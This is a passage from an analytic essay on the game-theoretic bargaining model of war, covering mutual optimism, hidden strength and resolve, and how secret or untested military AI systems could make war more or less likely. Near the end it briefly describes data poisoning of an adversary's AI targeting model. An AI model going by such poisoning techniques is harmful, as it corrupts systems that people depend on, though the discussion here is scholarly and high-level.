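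When only the costs of war are hidden, some procedure can always prevent war. An arbitrator could propose dividing the prize according to the known odds of winning, which in the example gives 0.6 to D and 0.4 to S. Each side would get a share equal to its chance of winning and avoid the costs of war, so each would prefer this to fighting, however small its costs. But a state can gain from its resolve only if there is some risk of war. A procedure that never leads to war must give resolute and reluctant states the same expected share, because if resolute states got more, reluctant ones could imitate them without risking a war.

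Hidden strength is harder to deal with, because an arbitrator has no agreed odds to work from. In the original example, a procedure that never leads to war must again give D the same share whether it is strong or weak. A strong D won't take less than 0.5, so S can get at most 0.5. But before S learns anything about D, it values war at 0.6 − 0.3q, which is more than 0.5 if q is below one third. In that case S would rather fight than accept any such procedure, whatever mediator or sequence of offers it involves.

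The table combines this result with S's choice of ultimatum.

| | A working system gives D a 0.6 chance | A working system gives D a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation can guarantee peace | q below 0.33 | q below 0.60 |
| Some negotiation could, but S's best ultimatum risks war | q from 0.33 to 0.60 | q from 0.60 to 0.71 |
| S's best ultimatum is safe | q above 0.60 | q above 0.71 |

When q is 0.1, nothing can guarantee peace, but S's ultimatum leads to war only one time in ten, so the top row is not necessarily the most dangerous.

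Fey and Ramsay prove the general result for two states that both have secrets about their strength. Each state, at its strongest, would estimate some probability of beating an average opponent. These two probabilities add up to more than 1, and the excess over 1 is a critical value. At least one procedure can guarantee peace if the total costs of war equal or exceed the critical value, but none can if the costs are lower. The more a secret weapon could shift the odds, the higher the critical value.

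When the costs of war are too low for any division of the prize to satisfy both sides, a third country could make up the difference. With q at 0.2, S values war at 0.54 and a strong D values it at 0.5, so the third country would have to add 0.04 of the prize's value to satisfy them both. This subsidy is modest, but it can approach the value of the whole prize when the costs of war are very low.

States may not use a peaceful procedure even when one is available. Fey and Ramsay show this with the model from Reed's (2003) *Information, Power, and War*, in which one state makes a single offer without knowing what its rival would accept. If D's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, some procedure can guarantee peace once the total costs of war reach 0.15, but S's best ultimatum avoids any risk of war only when they reach 0.3. Hidden costs can also lead S to pass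 up a peaceful procedure. Arbitration would give S 0.4, but when q is 0.4 the low offer is worth 0.6 to it. Leventoğlu notes that Fearon's trade-off between risk and reward returns once one state can dictate how the two sides bargain.

When Fey and Ramsay conclude that uncertainty about costs may be "relatively benign", they mean that good institutions could in principle deal with it. But in an ultimatum where D has the private information, hidden resolve is just as dangerous as hidden strength.

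### Attacks short of war

In models where every crisis ends in war or a settlement, states with greater hidden strength are generally at least as likely to fight as weaker ones. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add limited actions such as sanctions, drone strikes and cyberattacks, and find that stronger states can then be less likely to go to war. In one of their examples, a weak defender goes to war because its payoff is 0.1 from war and 0.05 from a limited attack. A strong defender chooses the limited attack because its payoff is 0.3 from that and 0.2 from war.

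Hidden strength makes a state less likely to start a war when it improves the state's options for limited attacks more than its prospects in war. Kenkel and Schram give the example of a state with secret cyber-exploits, which it could use in a full war or in a precise attack on a rival's infrastructure. They also describe how Israel, after discovering in 2006 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, used a secret electronic attack against Syrian air defences and destroyed the reactor in a single raid. An AI system that finds flaws in enemy software might likewise make its owner less likely to start a war. One that mainly helps armies hold ground would be more likely to follow the older pattern, in which hidden strength raises the risk of war.

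### Machines and the willingness to take losses

AI can also hide resolve. Lindsay argues that a state making threats has to show that it will suffer losses as well as inflict them, and that using machines is a poor way to show this because they do not bleed. The target cannot tell whether its attacker uses machines because they are the most effective weapons or because it cannot stand to lose soldiers. Game theorists would say that a resolute state that fights with machines "pools" with irresolute ones, meaning that they behave alike and an observer cannot tell them apart. The target has some reason to suspect weak resolve, because Kenkel and Schram point out that leaders who privately fear the domestic political consequences of a war may be especially willing to use drone strikes.

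The ultimatum model shows how this could undo the benefit of becoming stronger. Suppose D at first has a 0.3 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, and S knows both. S offers 0.2 and D accepts. D then buys autonomous weapons that everyone can see have raised its chance to 0.6. If S were still sure of D's cost, it would now offer 0.5. But S begins to wonder whether D would keep fighting once the machines ran out and people started dying. If D is resolute enough to do so, its cost is still 0.1. Otherwise, its cost is 0.4 and it would settle for 0.2. As long as S puts the probability of a resolute D below 0.6, it goes on offering 0.2. D has visibly doubled its chance of winning but gets no better offer, and if it is resolute, it now goes to war.

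This depends on S believing that the machines cannot do all the fighting. If they could, D's cost of war would be low, and S should take D's threats more seriously. Lindsay expects wars with AI to still be long and costly, which makes his argument more plausible, since a state in such a war would eventually have to risk its people.

Lindsay expects a target that doubts its attacker's resolve to test that resolve by killing civilians instead of fighting robots. As indirect evidence, he cites research by Gartzke and Walsh on Pakistan, where militants subjected to drone strikes carried out more attacks on civilians. This fits his account, but militants who cannot reach a drone's operators may attack civilians simply because civilians are within reach. The militants were also not a government bargaining over a settlement.

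An AI-enabled army could easily leave a rival unsure of both its strength and its resolve. Fey and Ramsay leave the case where both are hidden to future research, but the ultimatum model suggests that the rival may misread why an offer was refused. Suppose S offers 0.2 and D refuses. D may have a working system and a cost of war of 0.1, or it may have a system that doesn't work but care so much about the territory that its cost of war is close to zero. S's chance of winning is 0.4 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. If S attributes the refusal to resolve when the system works, it will enter the war badly overestimating its chance of winning.

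## Whether two rational states can both be optimistic

In the example of the targeting system, A was 90 percent confident that the system worked and B put the chance at 20 percent, because only A had seen the trials. But if A will fight only when the trials went well, B can work out how they went by watching what A does.

Suppose both states know that such trials go well one time in five. After good trials the system has a 90 percent chance of working in war, and after bad ones a 2.5 percent chance. B hasn't seen the results, so it estimates a 20 percent chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025). With war costs of 0.10 each, A values war at 0.66 after good trials and at 0.31 after bad ones. B offers A a share of 0.35. If A refuses and prepares to fight, B should conclude that the trials went well and raise its estimate to 90 percent, which ends the disagreement. B would then concede as much as 0.86,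 well above the 0.66 A expects from war, so a deal is easy.

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same beliefs and their estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), those estimates must be equal, even if the two have different information. Other economists extended the idea to trade. Two rational traders cannot both expect to gain from exchanging a risky asset if each knows that the other expects to gain, because each should consider what the other might know.

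### The case against mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, apply this reasoning to war and begin with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Three of Bob's possible numbers are lower than hers and only two are higher, so playing looks worthwhile. But Bob would decline with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, the best she can do is tie. She should therefore decline. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so neither plays with a 4. A player with a 5 would then face only a 5 or a 6, and should also decline. A player with a 6 would face only another 6, which means a certain tie and a fee, so nobody ever plays.

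Their theorem replaces the dice with private information about troops, tactics or allies. Its two main assumptions are that war happens only if both states stand firm, and that a state whose rival stands firm can always choose a settlement instead. The terms of that settlement may depend on the true balance of power but not on which state backed down. The theorem also assumes that the two states start from the same beliefs and that both know when a war is about to begin. Under these conditions, no equilibrium includes a war.

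The proof is short. Suppose some equilibrium did include war, and consider all the circumstances in which it would happen. In each of them, both states must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, or one of them would settle. Since both know when war is coming, this must also hold on average across all those circumstances. Let p1 and p2 be the two states' average chances of winning in them, r1 and r2 their average shares under the settlement, and c1 and c2 their average costs of war. Then

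p1 ≥ r1 + c1 and p2 ≥ r2 + c2

Adding the two inequalities gives p1 + p2 ≥ r1 + r2 + c1 + c2. The chances of winning, p1 and p2, add up to 1, and so do the shares, r1 and r2. The total cost of war, c1 + c2, must therefore be zero or less, which contradicts the assumption that war is costly.

In this model, leaders still do not fight if they are irrational in certain ways, such as ignoring bad news or failing to notice what a silence implies. War becomes possible if leaders can rule out what is true, or if the two states start with different beliefs that no difference in information explains.

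Fey and Ramsay wanted a setting in which optimism on both sides was the only possible cause of war, so they assumed that any state that was not optimistic could stop it. They do not claim that every crisis meets their assumptions, or deny that private information causes wars by other routes. But they think historians should look again at cases such as 1914. They cite Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who expected a war with Russia within a year or two and wanted to fight while Germany could still come out of it fairly well. His reasoning describes a commitment problem, which does not require Germany to have been optimistic.

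### When one state can start a war alone

Governments do not normally need an enemy's consent to attack. Slantchev and Tarar base their reply on this point and use an example to show how much the assumption of consent matters. Two states, S and D, each have an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 0.25, so both value war at 0.25. The available settlement gives S 0.8 and D 0.2. Both states know all of this. D would rather fight, but if it stands firm, S chooses the settlement and D gets 0.2. No war occurs, even though D wants one and neither state is uncertain about anything. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that peace in Fey and Ramsay's theorem results from one state's power to impose terms on the other, and that mutual optimism has nothing to do with it.

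They are right about this case, but the example does not refute the reasoning in the dice game. Alice declines to play a 5 because of what Bob's agreement reveals, and a state could draw the same kind of inference even without a veto over war.

They answer this by comparing trade with crises. A trader gains nothing by offering a bet on a bad hand, so the offer is good evidence of a strong one. A government with a bad hand may still threaten war in the hope that its rival will give way. In the targeting example, an A whose trials went badly might also refuse 0.35 and move troops to the border. If many such states bluff, B learns little from A's preparations and has little reason to abandon its estimate of 20 percent. A bluffing A would not attack, so an attack would show B that A was not bluffing, but by then the war would have begun.

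Fey and Ramsay argued that two states with a "hot line" could still avoid war at the last moment, because at least one of them would want to call and make an acceptable offer. To test this, Slantchev and Tarar built a game in which D is dissatisfied with the status quo and S can reopen talks every time D rejects an offer. War never happens in this game, but D never gains anything either, however strong it is, because S is content with the status quo and can keep talking forever. D can pressure S only if the talks can end.

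They also dispute that a refusal always removes optimism. In a version with three types, D would win with probability 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and war costs each side 0.1. S thinks the chances of these types are 20, 33 and 47 percent. It offers 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a refusal, S knows that D is not the weakest type and puts the chance that it is the strongest at 37.5 percent, but S would still risk war. If it could make one more final offer, it would choose 0.4, which the strongest type would refuse, over 0.65, which both remaining types would accept. The example assumes that D did not expect the second offer, since a weak D that did expect it would turn down the first.

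Slantchev and Tarar base their own case for mutual optimism on the ultimatum model, in which S makes one offer to a D whose strength it does not know. They call S optimistic when it thinks D is likely enough to be weak for the low offer to be worth the risk, and D optimistic when it is in fact strong. If D would win with probability 0.6 when strong and 0.3 when weak, as before, S is optimistic whenever q, its estimate of the chance that D is strong, is below 0.6. Only an optimistic S makes the low offer and only a strong D refuses it, so war occurs if and only if both are optimistic. They still regard this war as requiring both states' choices, because S could have prevented it by making a better offer and D could have prevented it by accepting the low one.

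### When both states have secrets

In a draft reply, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) object that D is simply strong in this model. D knows the true odds, and they do not see how a state can be optimistic about something it knows. They also find the definition circular, because S counts as optimistic when q is below the threshold for making a risky offer, which links optimism to risky offers by definition.

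They then gave S private information too, by adding a slight chance that S is a little stronger or weaker than D expects. Under a standard restriction on what D may believe after an unexpected offer, even a weak D must now sometimes refuse and fight, so war no longer coincides exactly with mutual optimism. But the probability that a weak D fights shrinks towards zero as the chance that S differs from D's expectation shrinks. Slantchev and Tarar's rule would still be nearly right whenever one side's uncertainty is very small.

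The more serious challenge comes from an example in which both states have important secrets. Each holds half of a prize and keeps it unless either state attacks. There is a new and unproven military technology, and Fey and Ramsay mention poison gas and tanks in the First World War and drones in the early 1990s as possible cases. Each state is equally likely to have a usable weapon, a defence against it, or neither, and knows only its own situation. The table gives the first state's chance of winning and, in brackets, what happens in equilibrium.

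| First state has | Second state has the weapon | Second state has a defence | Second state has neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon | 0.5 (war) | 0.3 (war) | 0.9 (war) |
| A defence | 0.7 (war) | 0.5 (peace) | 0.5 (peace) |
| Neither | 0.1 (war) | 0.5 (peace) | 0.5 (peace) |

A state that knows only its own situation can estimate its chance of winning by averaging across its row. The chance is 17/30, or about 0.57, if it has the weapon or a defence, and 11/30, or about 0.37, if it has neither. The example works for any cost of war below 1/15, such as 0.05 for each state. At that cost, a state with the weapon or a defence values war at about 0.52, more than the half it already holds, and Fey and Ramsay call such a state optimistic. A state with neither values war at about 0.32.

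Yet only states with the weapon attack. A state's choice matters only if its rival does not attack, so it should decide as if the rival has a defence or neither technology. Against such rivals, a state with the weapon wins 60 percent of the time on average, which makes an attack worth 0.55. A state with a defence wins only 50 percent of the time, so an attack is worth 0.45 and it stays at peace. It was optimistic because it would do well against a rival with the weapon, but that rival would have attacked anyway.

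When both states have a defence, both are optimistic and there is peace. Their war payoffs add up to 1.03, so under the disagreement condition, which takes beliefs as given, they could not have reached a deal. When one state has the weapon and the other has neither weapon nor defence, there is war although only one is optimistic. Mutual optimism is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for war in this example, and Fey and Ramsay show that the example has no other equilibrium.

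They also call the link between mutual optimism and war "just coincidental", but their own numbers do not support this. War breaks out in three of the four pairings in which both states are optimistic, in two of the four in which only one is, and in none in which neither is. They compare war to the light in an office that two students share. Either student can turn it on, so a lit office does not mean that both are there, but the light is still more likely to be on when they are.

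In another of their examples, war breaks out without any optimism. One state in three has a vulnerability, and a sound state beats a vulnerable one with probability 0.65. All other fights are even. If war costs 0.1, its expected value is 0.45 for a sound state and 0.3 for a vulnerable one, so neither has reason to give up the half it keeps in peace. One equilibrium is peaceful. In another, every sound state attacks because it expects a sound rival to attack regardless. Its choice then matters only against a vulnerable rival, and attacking one is worth 0.55, more than the half it would keep in peace. War happens eight times in nine. This is closer to a panic than to a disagreement about strength, since it depends on each state expecting the other to attack.

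Two general results apply when either state can start a war and bargaining cannot change the terms of peace. First, if there is any chance that even one state is optimistic, every equilibrium in which states do not choose at random carries some risk of war, because an optimistic state would gain by attacking if the other were going to keep the peace. If there is no such chance, a peaceful equilibrium exists. Second, mutual optimism is never necessary for war. In every equilibrium that includes war, war sometimes occurs when at most one state is optimistic.

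Fey and Ramsay also allow the two states to bargain. They adopt the definition of mutual optimism that fits the disagreement condition, under which the two states' war payoffs add up to more than the prize. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.8, equally strong states each win with probability 0.5, and war costs each side 0.05. A strong state then values war at 0.6 and a weak one at 0.3, so the two are mutually optimistic only if both are strong. But in every equilibrium, a strong state rejects the offer it receives, even from a weak state, so war also occurs between states whose payoffs add up to 0.9, which is less than the prize.

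When states' strengths vary over a continuous range, mutual optimism may be necessary for war or sufficient for it, but never both. Fey and Ramsay (2019) write in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* that their 2016 article on the bargaining model reached this conclusion under several definitions of mutual optimism.

### Two reasons to want a war

Intuitively, only a player with a high number wants to play the dice game. Debs argues in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis* that states are different, because a highly resolute state may attack even if it expects to lose. Its enemy sees that it is eager to fight but cannot tell whether the state has favorable information about the balance of power or cares a great deal about the stakes.

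In the targeting example, suppose A is equally likely to be resolute, with a cost of war close to zero, or to have the cost of 0.10 assumed earlier. A resolute A values war at about 0.41 even after bad trials, so it refuses B's offer of 0.35, as an A with good trials does. B now expects a refusal 60 percent of the time. Only a third of refusals follow good trials, so a refusal raises B's estimate that the system works from 20 percent to about 32 percent, rather than to 90 percent as before. B will then concede at most 0.63, but an A with good trials and a cost of 0.10 will not take less than 0.66, so they reach no deal even though B has drawn the correct inference from A's refusal.

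This may also explain why Fearon knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness made leaders less confident of victory. If firmness usually reflects resolve more than strength, leaders who see it have little reason to lower their estimate of their chances of winning.

Debs adds that leaders' statements about their prospects are poor evidence of what they believe, since predicting a quick victory protects a leader's honour and motivates the troops even if the leader privately doubts it. A government that fights out of resolve could also claim to be confident in its technology, so rivals would have reason to discount confident statements about military AI.

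When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. In Debs's account, the Russians probably lacked confidence in victory but preferred war because their resolve was high, while German and French leaders welcomed their enemy's decision for war because they were convinced it justified their own offensive plans. This is better evidence that both sides were eager to fight than that both expected to do well. Because war is costly, the two sides' payoffs from it can add up to more than the prize only if their estimates of their chances of winning add up to more than 1. If Russia was doubtful, Germany would have had to be very confident to meet that condition. But Moltke's fear that Russia would grow stronger could have made Germany just as eager without that confidence. Whatever happened in 1914, Debs's model shows that rational states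 can remain optimistic when facing an eager enemy.

### How much of the quarrel is about words

The participants use "mutual optimism" for several different conditions.

| Source | Who has a secret | Mutual optimism means | Relation to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fey and Ramsay, 2007 | Both states | Each puts its chance of winning above its share of the settlement | No war occurs if both must agree to fight |
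| Slantchev and Tarar | One state | One thinks its rival weak enough to risk a low offer, and the rival is strong | War occurs exactly when both are optimistic |
| Fey and Ramsay, 2011, fixed settlement | Both states | Each values war, after costs, above its share of the settlement | Never necessary, and not always sufficient |
| Fey and Ramsay, 2011, bargaining | Both states | The two war payoffs add up to more than the prize | Never both necessary and sufficient |

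In the ultimatum example, suppose q is 0.4 and D is strong. S offers 0.2, D refuses, and they fight. For Slantchev and Tarar, this is mutual optimism because q is below 0.6. It doesn't qualify if mutual optimism means that the payoffs add up to more than the prize, because they add up to 0.98 and exceed 1 only when q is below one third. For Fey and Ramsay, it cannot be mutual optimism because D has no uncertainty. Nobody disputes that the war occurs, how likely it is, or that S's ignorance of D's strength causes it. This part of the disagreement is about terminology, with Slantchev and Tarar treating the gamble on a low offer as the way mutual optimism causes war and Fey and Ramsay treating it as a separate cause.

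The rest of the question does not depend on definitions. Whether a state should lose confidence when its enemy is willing to fight depends on how often weak states bluff and how often resolute ones fight without expecting to win. The result in Fey and Ramsay's example is not a matter of definition either. Two states with a defence keep the peace, although anyone who looked only at each state's private beliefs would have predicted war.

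### Two states with secret AI capabilities

When two governments are both hiding what their military AI can do, their situation is more like the example with the weapon and the defence than like an ultimatum. The weapon could be an autonomous strike system and the defence a way of jamming it. A government with a working strike system will attack if it expects more from war than from the peace on offer, whether or not its rival is overconfident. There is a war even if the rival has neither system and knows that it is weak.

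That result assumes that the terms of peace cannot change. If they could, the weaker state might offer the stronger one concessions not to attack. But it would have to know that concessions were needed, and a state whose system works only while it is secret cannot safely reveal that system to demand better terms. Secrecy can therefore keep the terms from changing even when nothing else prevents the two governments from bargaining.

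Higher costs of war can make peace possible without guaranteeing it. If war costs each state 0.08 instead of 0.05, no state in the example is optimistic and a peaceful equilibrium appears. But the old equilibrium, in which states with the weapon attack, also remains possible until the cost reaches 0.1.

Better intelligence on one side can cause a war. Fey and Ramsay find that when both states are optimistic, giving one of them full information always leads to war, even if the two would otherwise have stayed at peace. Suppose both states have a jammer, the first discovers everything the second has, and the second knows this. The first state would never choose to attack a rival it knows has a jammer, whatever it has itself, so the second learns nothing from the absence of an attack. The second state still puts its chance of winning at 0.57 and values war at 0.52, which is more than the 0.5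 it gets from peace, so it attacks. Because its rival also has a jammer, the war is actually worth only 0.45 to it.

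## Differing beliefs and untested weapons

In Fey and Ramsay's example, a state that has a jammer knows that the jammer works. But a state with a new AI system may have self-uncertainty, or uncertainty about how well its own weapons will perform, because nobody has yet used the system in a war.

### When nobody knows whether it works

Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 if its AI targeting system works in war and 0.3 if it fails, and war costs each side 0.10. If both states put the chance that it works at 50 percent, both give A a 0.55 chance of winning. A will accept a share of 0.45 or more and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can easily reach a deal.

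The bargaining range would still be 0.20 wide even if A were certain to win with a working system and certain to lose without one. Both sides would put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and qA − qB would still be zero.

A later public trial could upset the deal. If A has settled for 0.55 and the trial shows that the system works, A will ask for more because war is now worth 0.70 to it. If the system fails, B will ask for more. But both sides would have seen the result, so they could agree on new terms, and the prospect of a trial gives neither a reason to fight before it happens. B values war at 0.35 before the trial. After the trial, B can count on at least 0.10 if the system works and 0.60 if it doesn't, which also averages 0.35.

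A's uncertainty about its own system also limits how much it can hide. Suppose A runs private trials that predict combat performance poorly, so that good results raise its estimate of the chance that the system works from 50 percent to only 60. B, which hasn't seen the results, stays at 50. The left side of the condition is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, far below the total costs of 0.20. If good results had instead made A certain that the system works, the left side would be 0.25, and there would be no deal unless B learned something from A's behaviour. Poor tests therefore reduce the danger from private information, provided that A's leaders know how poor the tests are.

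### Different theories of what wins wars

All of this assumes a common prior, meaning that two states with the same information would hold the same beliefs. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) drops that assumption. It models war as a random walk, a series of battles that move the two sides back and forth while they bargain. The two governments start with different beliefs about who would prevail if the war were fought to a decisive end, even if neither is hiding anything. Smith and Stam attribute the disagreement to "underlying differences in how actors think the world works".

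A's officers might believe that faster targeting decides battles and that their system has an 80 percent chance of working. B's officers might believe that such software fails under jamming and confusion, and give A's system a 30 percent chance. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.70 and will not accept less than 0.60. B puts A's chance at 0.45 and will not concede more than 0.55. The left side of the condition is (0.8 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 0.25, which exceeds the total costs of 0.20, so no deal exists.

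B also learns nothing from A's readiness to fight, because B already knew that A was confident and thinks A is wrong. B would learn something if A had seen secret trials.

Sharing data might not help either. Suppose a system that will work in war passes a trial 80 percent of the time, and one that will fail in war passes 40 percent of the time. If both states accept those figures, one pass that both observe raises A's estimate to 89 percent and B's to 46. The left side falls only to 0.21, still too high for a deal, and it takes a second pass to bring it to 0.15. But B may think that a trial on A's own test range is no evidence of how a system will perform in war, because a bad system passes there as often as a good one. B then stays at 30 percent whatever the results. A's first pass widens the gap between the two estimates, and the left side rises to 0.29.

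Fey and Ramsay (2005) reply in *The Common Priors Assumption* that two countries with the same priors can draw different lessons from the same event if they already know different things. In one of their examples, A and B watch a new weapon in somebody else's war. A has narrowed the truth to two equally likely possibilities and would beat B in only one of them, so it puts its chance of victory at one half. B has not ruled out a third possibility, in which A would also lose, so it puts A's chance at one third. Both then learn that the losing possibility they had both considered is false. A is now certain of victory, while B puts A's chance at one half.

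If war cost the two sides a total of 0.20, a deal would have been possible with the first gap of 0.17 but not with the new gap of 0.50, even though both sides had learned the same thing. This is still a case of private information, because A could end the disagreement by showing B why the third possibility is false, if B believed the explanation.

They also think the rival view, that nations fight because their priors differ, explains almost nothing. Schooling, culture and experience are all sources of information, they argue, so a modeller can represent them without giving up the common prior. If different priors are not differences in information, it is unclear what they are, and the rival view is much like saying that nations fight "because they like to". A theorist who can choose the priors freely can explain any war by setting them far enough apart.

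In *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, Smith and Stam (2006) reply that their approach suits the question they set out to answer, which was how rational rivals who disagree might resolve their disagreement during a war. Answering that question does not require explaining where the disagreement came from. Their model also yields a falsifiable prediction that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one.

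The objection is strong against anyone who infers the priors from the war they are meant to explain, but weaker if the priors are visible beforehand in a state's doctrine, training or purchases. Officers who doubt an untested system are less likely to buy it, so the states that own one will tend to be those that think well of it. This is a reason to expect owners to rate the system more highly than their opponents do, and that kind of disagreement makes war more likely. Even if a general's outlook is only information built up over a thirty-year career, the general could not pass it all to an enemy during a two-week crisis. The disagreement would therefore last long enough to matter whether it came from differing priors or from private information.

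### Leaders who are too sure

Beliefs can also diverge because people reason badly. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson blames what psychologists call positive illusions, which are people's exaggerated ideas of their own virtue, their control over events and their future. His essay *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023) adds that states also exaggerate the threats they face. He considers the two biases compatible because people can overrate themselves and still exaggerate the danger others pose.

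In the bargaining model, overconfidence and fear can have opposite effects, although Johnson thinks the combination is likely to lead to disaster. B concedes less if it overrates its own army, because it then underrates A's chances, but concedes more if fear makes it overrate A's AI system, which raises qB. Fear is more likely to cause war when it concerns A's intentions, since B may then expect any concession to lead to another demand.

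Johnson cites Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. Like Blainey's cases, this leaves out the crises that leaders settled. The optimism may also come too late to explain the decision to fight. Johnson and Tierney (2011), in *The Rubicon Theory of War*, argue that people become more closed-minded and overconfident once they have made a decision. If so, some of the confidence on the eve of war results from the decision to fight, although it could still prevent a last-minute settlement.

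There is little direct evidence on whether leaders systematically overrate their chances of victory. Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, knew of none showing that they do, because such beliefs are hard to observe. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, comes closer to direct evidence with a survey of nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials made over 60,000 estimates of the chance that some statement was true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only about 58 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

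Overconfidence of this kind prevents a deal only when it makes the two sides' predictions diverge. Suppose A's planners are 90 percent sure that the targeting system will work and B's are 90 percent sure that it will fail. The left side of the condition is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and no deal exists. If each side had only the 58 percent confidence that was justified for such judgements in Friedman's survey, the left side would be 0.08. If both were 90 percent sure that the system would work, both would probably be too confident, but they would agree on the odds.

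Friedman also found that people were biased towards believing whatever statement they were asked to consider. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the average answers added up to 110 percent. He suggests that this bias may contribute to mutual optimism, since each government asks whether it will win. But if rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning also added up to 1.10, that would rule out a deal only when the total costs of war were below 0.10.

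The officials Friedman surveyed were answering questions quickly, not deciding whether to go to war, and two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence made them noticeably more accurate. Assessments made for real decisions may be better. Friedman notes that an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found the analysts underconfident.

### Certainty without optimism

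A leader can be too certain of an estimate even when the estimate isn't too optimistic. In *Knowing the unknown unknowns*, Mitzen and Schweller (2011) link the onset of war to misplaced certainty, which means being surer than the evidence allows. The ultimatum model shows how such certainty could make war more likely. Suppose D's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, D knows what it is, and each side loses 0.10 by fighting. If S recognizes its uncertainty, its best offer is 0.4, which D refuses one time in three. If S is convinced that the chance is exactly 0.45, the middle of the range, it offers 0.35 and expects D to accept, but D refuses half the time. S has not underestimated D on average, but its certainty has raised the risk of war from a third to a half.

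The result depends on D knowing its own strength. If D's strength rests on a weapon that nobody has tested, D also has to rely on the average, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.45 and accepts the offer of 0.35. In this model, misplaced certainty about an untested weapon is therefore harmless as long as it doesn't change the average estimate.

In *Are You Certain?*, Schub analysed more than 850 texts by individual speakers, taken from declassified documents on 44 American crises during the Cold War. The results support his view that certainty about an opponent's military favours peace when the available information justifies it, but can make war more likely when it does not. He expects unjustified certainty most often where leaders have no combat experience, or where the officials who run diplomacy have no part in estimating the opponent's military strength. Governments restrict who may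 know about secret AI programmes, which could easily exclude those officials from the estimates.

### Mistaking a rich rival for an easy one

Serena shows that leaders can overestimate what they will gain from war even when they judge their chances of victory correctly on average. They do so when they overlook that larger prizes are harder to win. In Serena's simplest example, each of two states is equally likely to be rich or poor and knows only its own wealth. The winner takes both states' wealth. Equally wealthy states have even chances of winning, and a rich state is more likely to beat a poor one than to lose to it.

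Suppose a rich state has resources worth 1, a poor state has none, and a poor state is equally likely to face either kind of opponent. A rich state beats a poor one with probability 0.8, and the winner of any war pays a cost of 0.4. A poor state that goes to war then loses 0.04 on average, because it wins half the time against another poor state, which has nothing to take, and only one time in five against a rich one. If it instead multiplied its average chance of winning (35 percent) by the average resources it could take minus the cost (0.5 minus 0.4), it would expect to gain 0.035, and war would look slightly better than peace, which leaves it with nothing.

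Serena proves that this error makes war look better than it is to both weak and strong states whenever stronger rivals are also more valuable to conquer. He calls the result mutual optimism, though the states' inflated estimates of what they would gain from war do not necessarily add up to more than the whole prize. A government hoping to capture a rival's chip factories could make this error, because the rival with the most factories may also have the most AI to defend them. The error has no effect in a dispute over a fixed piece of territory.

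### What armies know about their own AI

AI now has some combat record. The defence analyst Scharre (2026) describes the conflict with Iran as the United States' first experience of a new era of warfare, shaped by drones and AI. But that record is less useful for predicting a war with China, whose forces are much stronger than Iran's. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the scarcity of combat data limits how well AI can predict the outcome of combat. Deception and gaps in sensor coverage also distort commanders' data about both friendly and enemy forces. A thin combat record by itself leaves A and B with the same doubt.

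Much the same is true of performance that drops in new conditions. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects AI's errors in civilian uses to appear in war too, perhaps more often and with worse consequences. She finds that the Pentagon lacks tools for predicting how accurate its AI-enabled weapons will be. Individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures, but she sees no sign of department-wide ones that could inform decisions in a command centre. If officials cannot predict how well a system will perform, they have no forecast to withhold from Beijing.

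Weak tools also leave more room for wishful thinking. Johnson expects bias to matter most when relative power is ambiguous, and a government can be badly wrong about its own forces, as Russia was in 2022. Companies that sell military AI have a reason to present it favorably, and so does an armed service that wants money to buy it. A's leaders hear more of this than B's do, so it tends to push qA up. The effect on qB depends on what B's suppliers sell. A firm selling a jammer will play down A's system, while one that wants to build B a similar system will exaggerate what A's can do.

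Two governments can also disagree about a weapon with a good combat record. Israel's Iron Dome tracks incoming missiles and launches interceptors without waiting for a human decision. According to Kuntz, it has reportedly stopped 90 percent of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, but enough missiles arriving fast enough would overwhelm any such defence. If A bought a similar system, its officers might expect it to stop 90 percent of B's missiles, while B's officers planned to overwhelm it. Both sides would know the record but disagree about whether it applied to a much larger attack. This disagreement is closer to Smith and Stam's clash of theories than to private information.

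An enemy's ability to adapt can leave the two governments in agreement about A's system or cause them to disagree. If both expect B to find countermeasures and lower their estimates of the system equally, adaptation creates no disagreement. But B may have found a countermeasure already. Texas National Security Review's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* describes data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts bad data into a model's training data. If B has done this to A's targeting system, B has private information about A's weapon. B then has good reason to expect the system to fail, while A, relying on its own trials, does not.

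Kuntz wants the Pentagon to develop better ways of predicting what its systems will do. Better predictions would make it harder for vendors and hopeful commanders to mislead a government about its own strength. They would also give that government information to hide, as decisive private trials did for A.

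## Signals and demonstrations of secret capabilities

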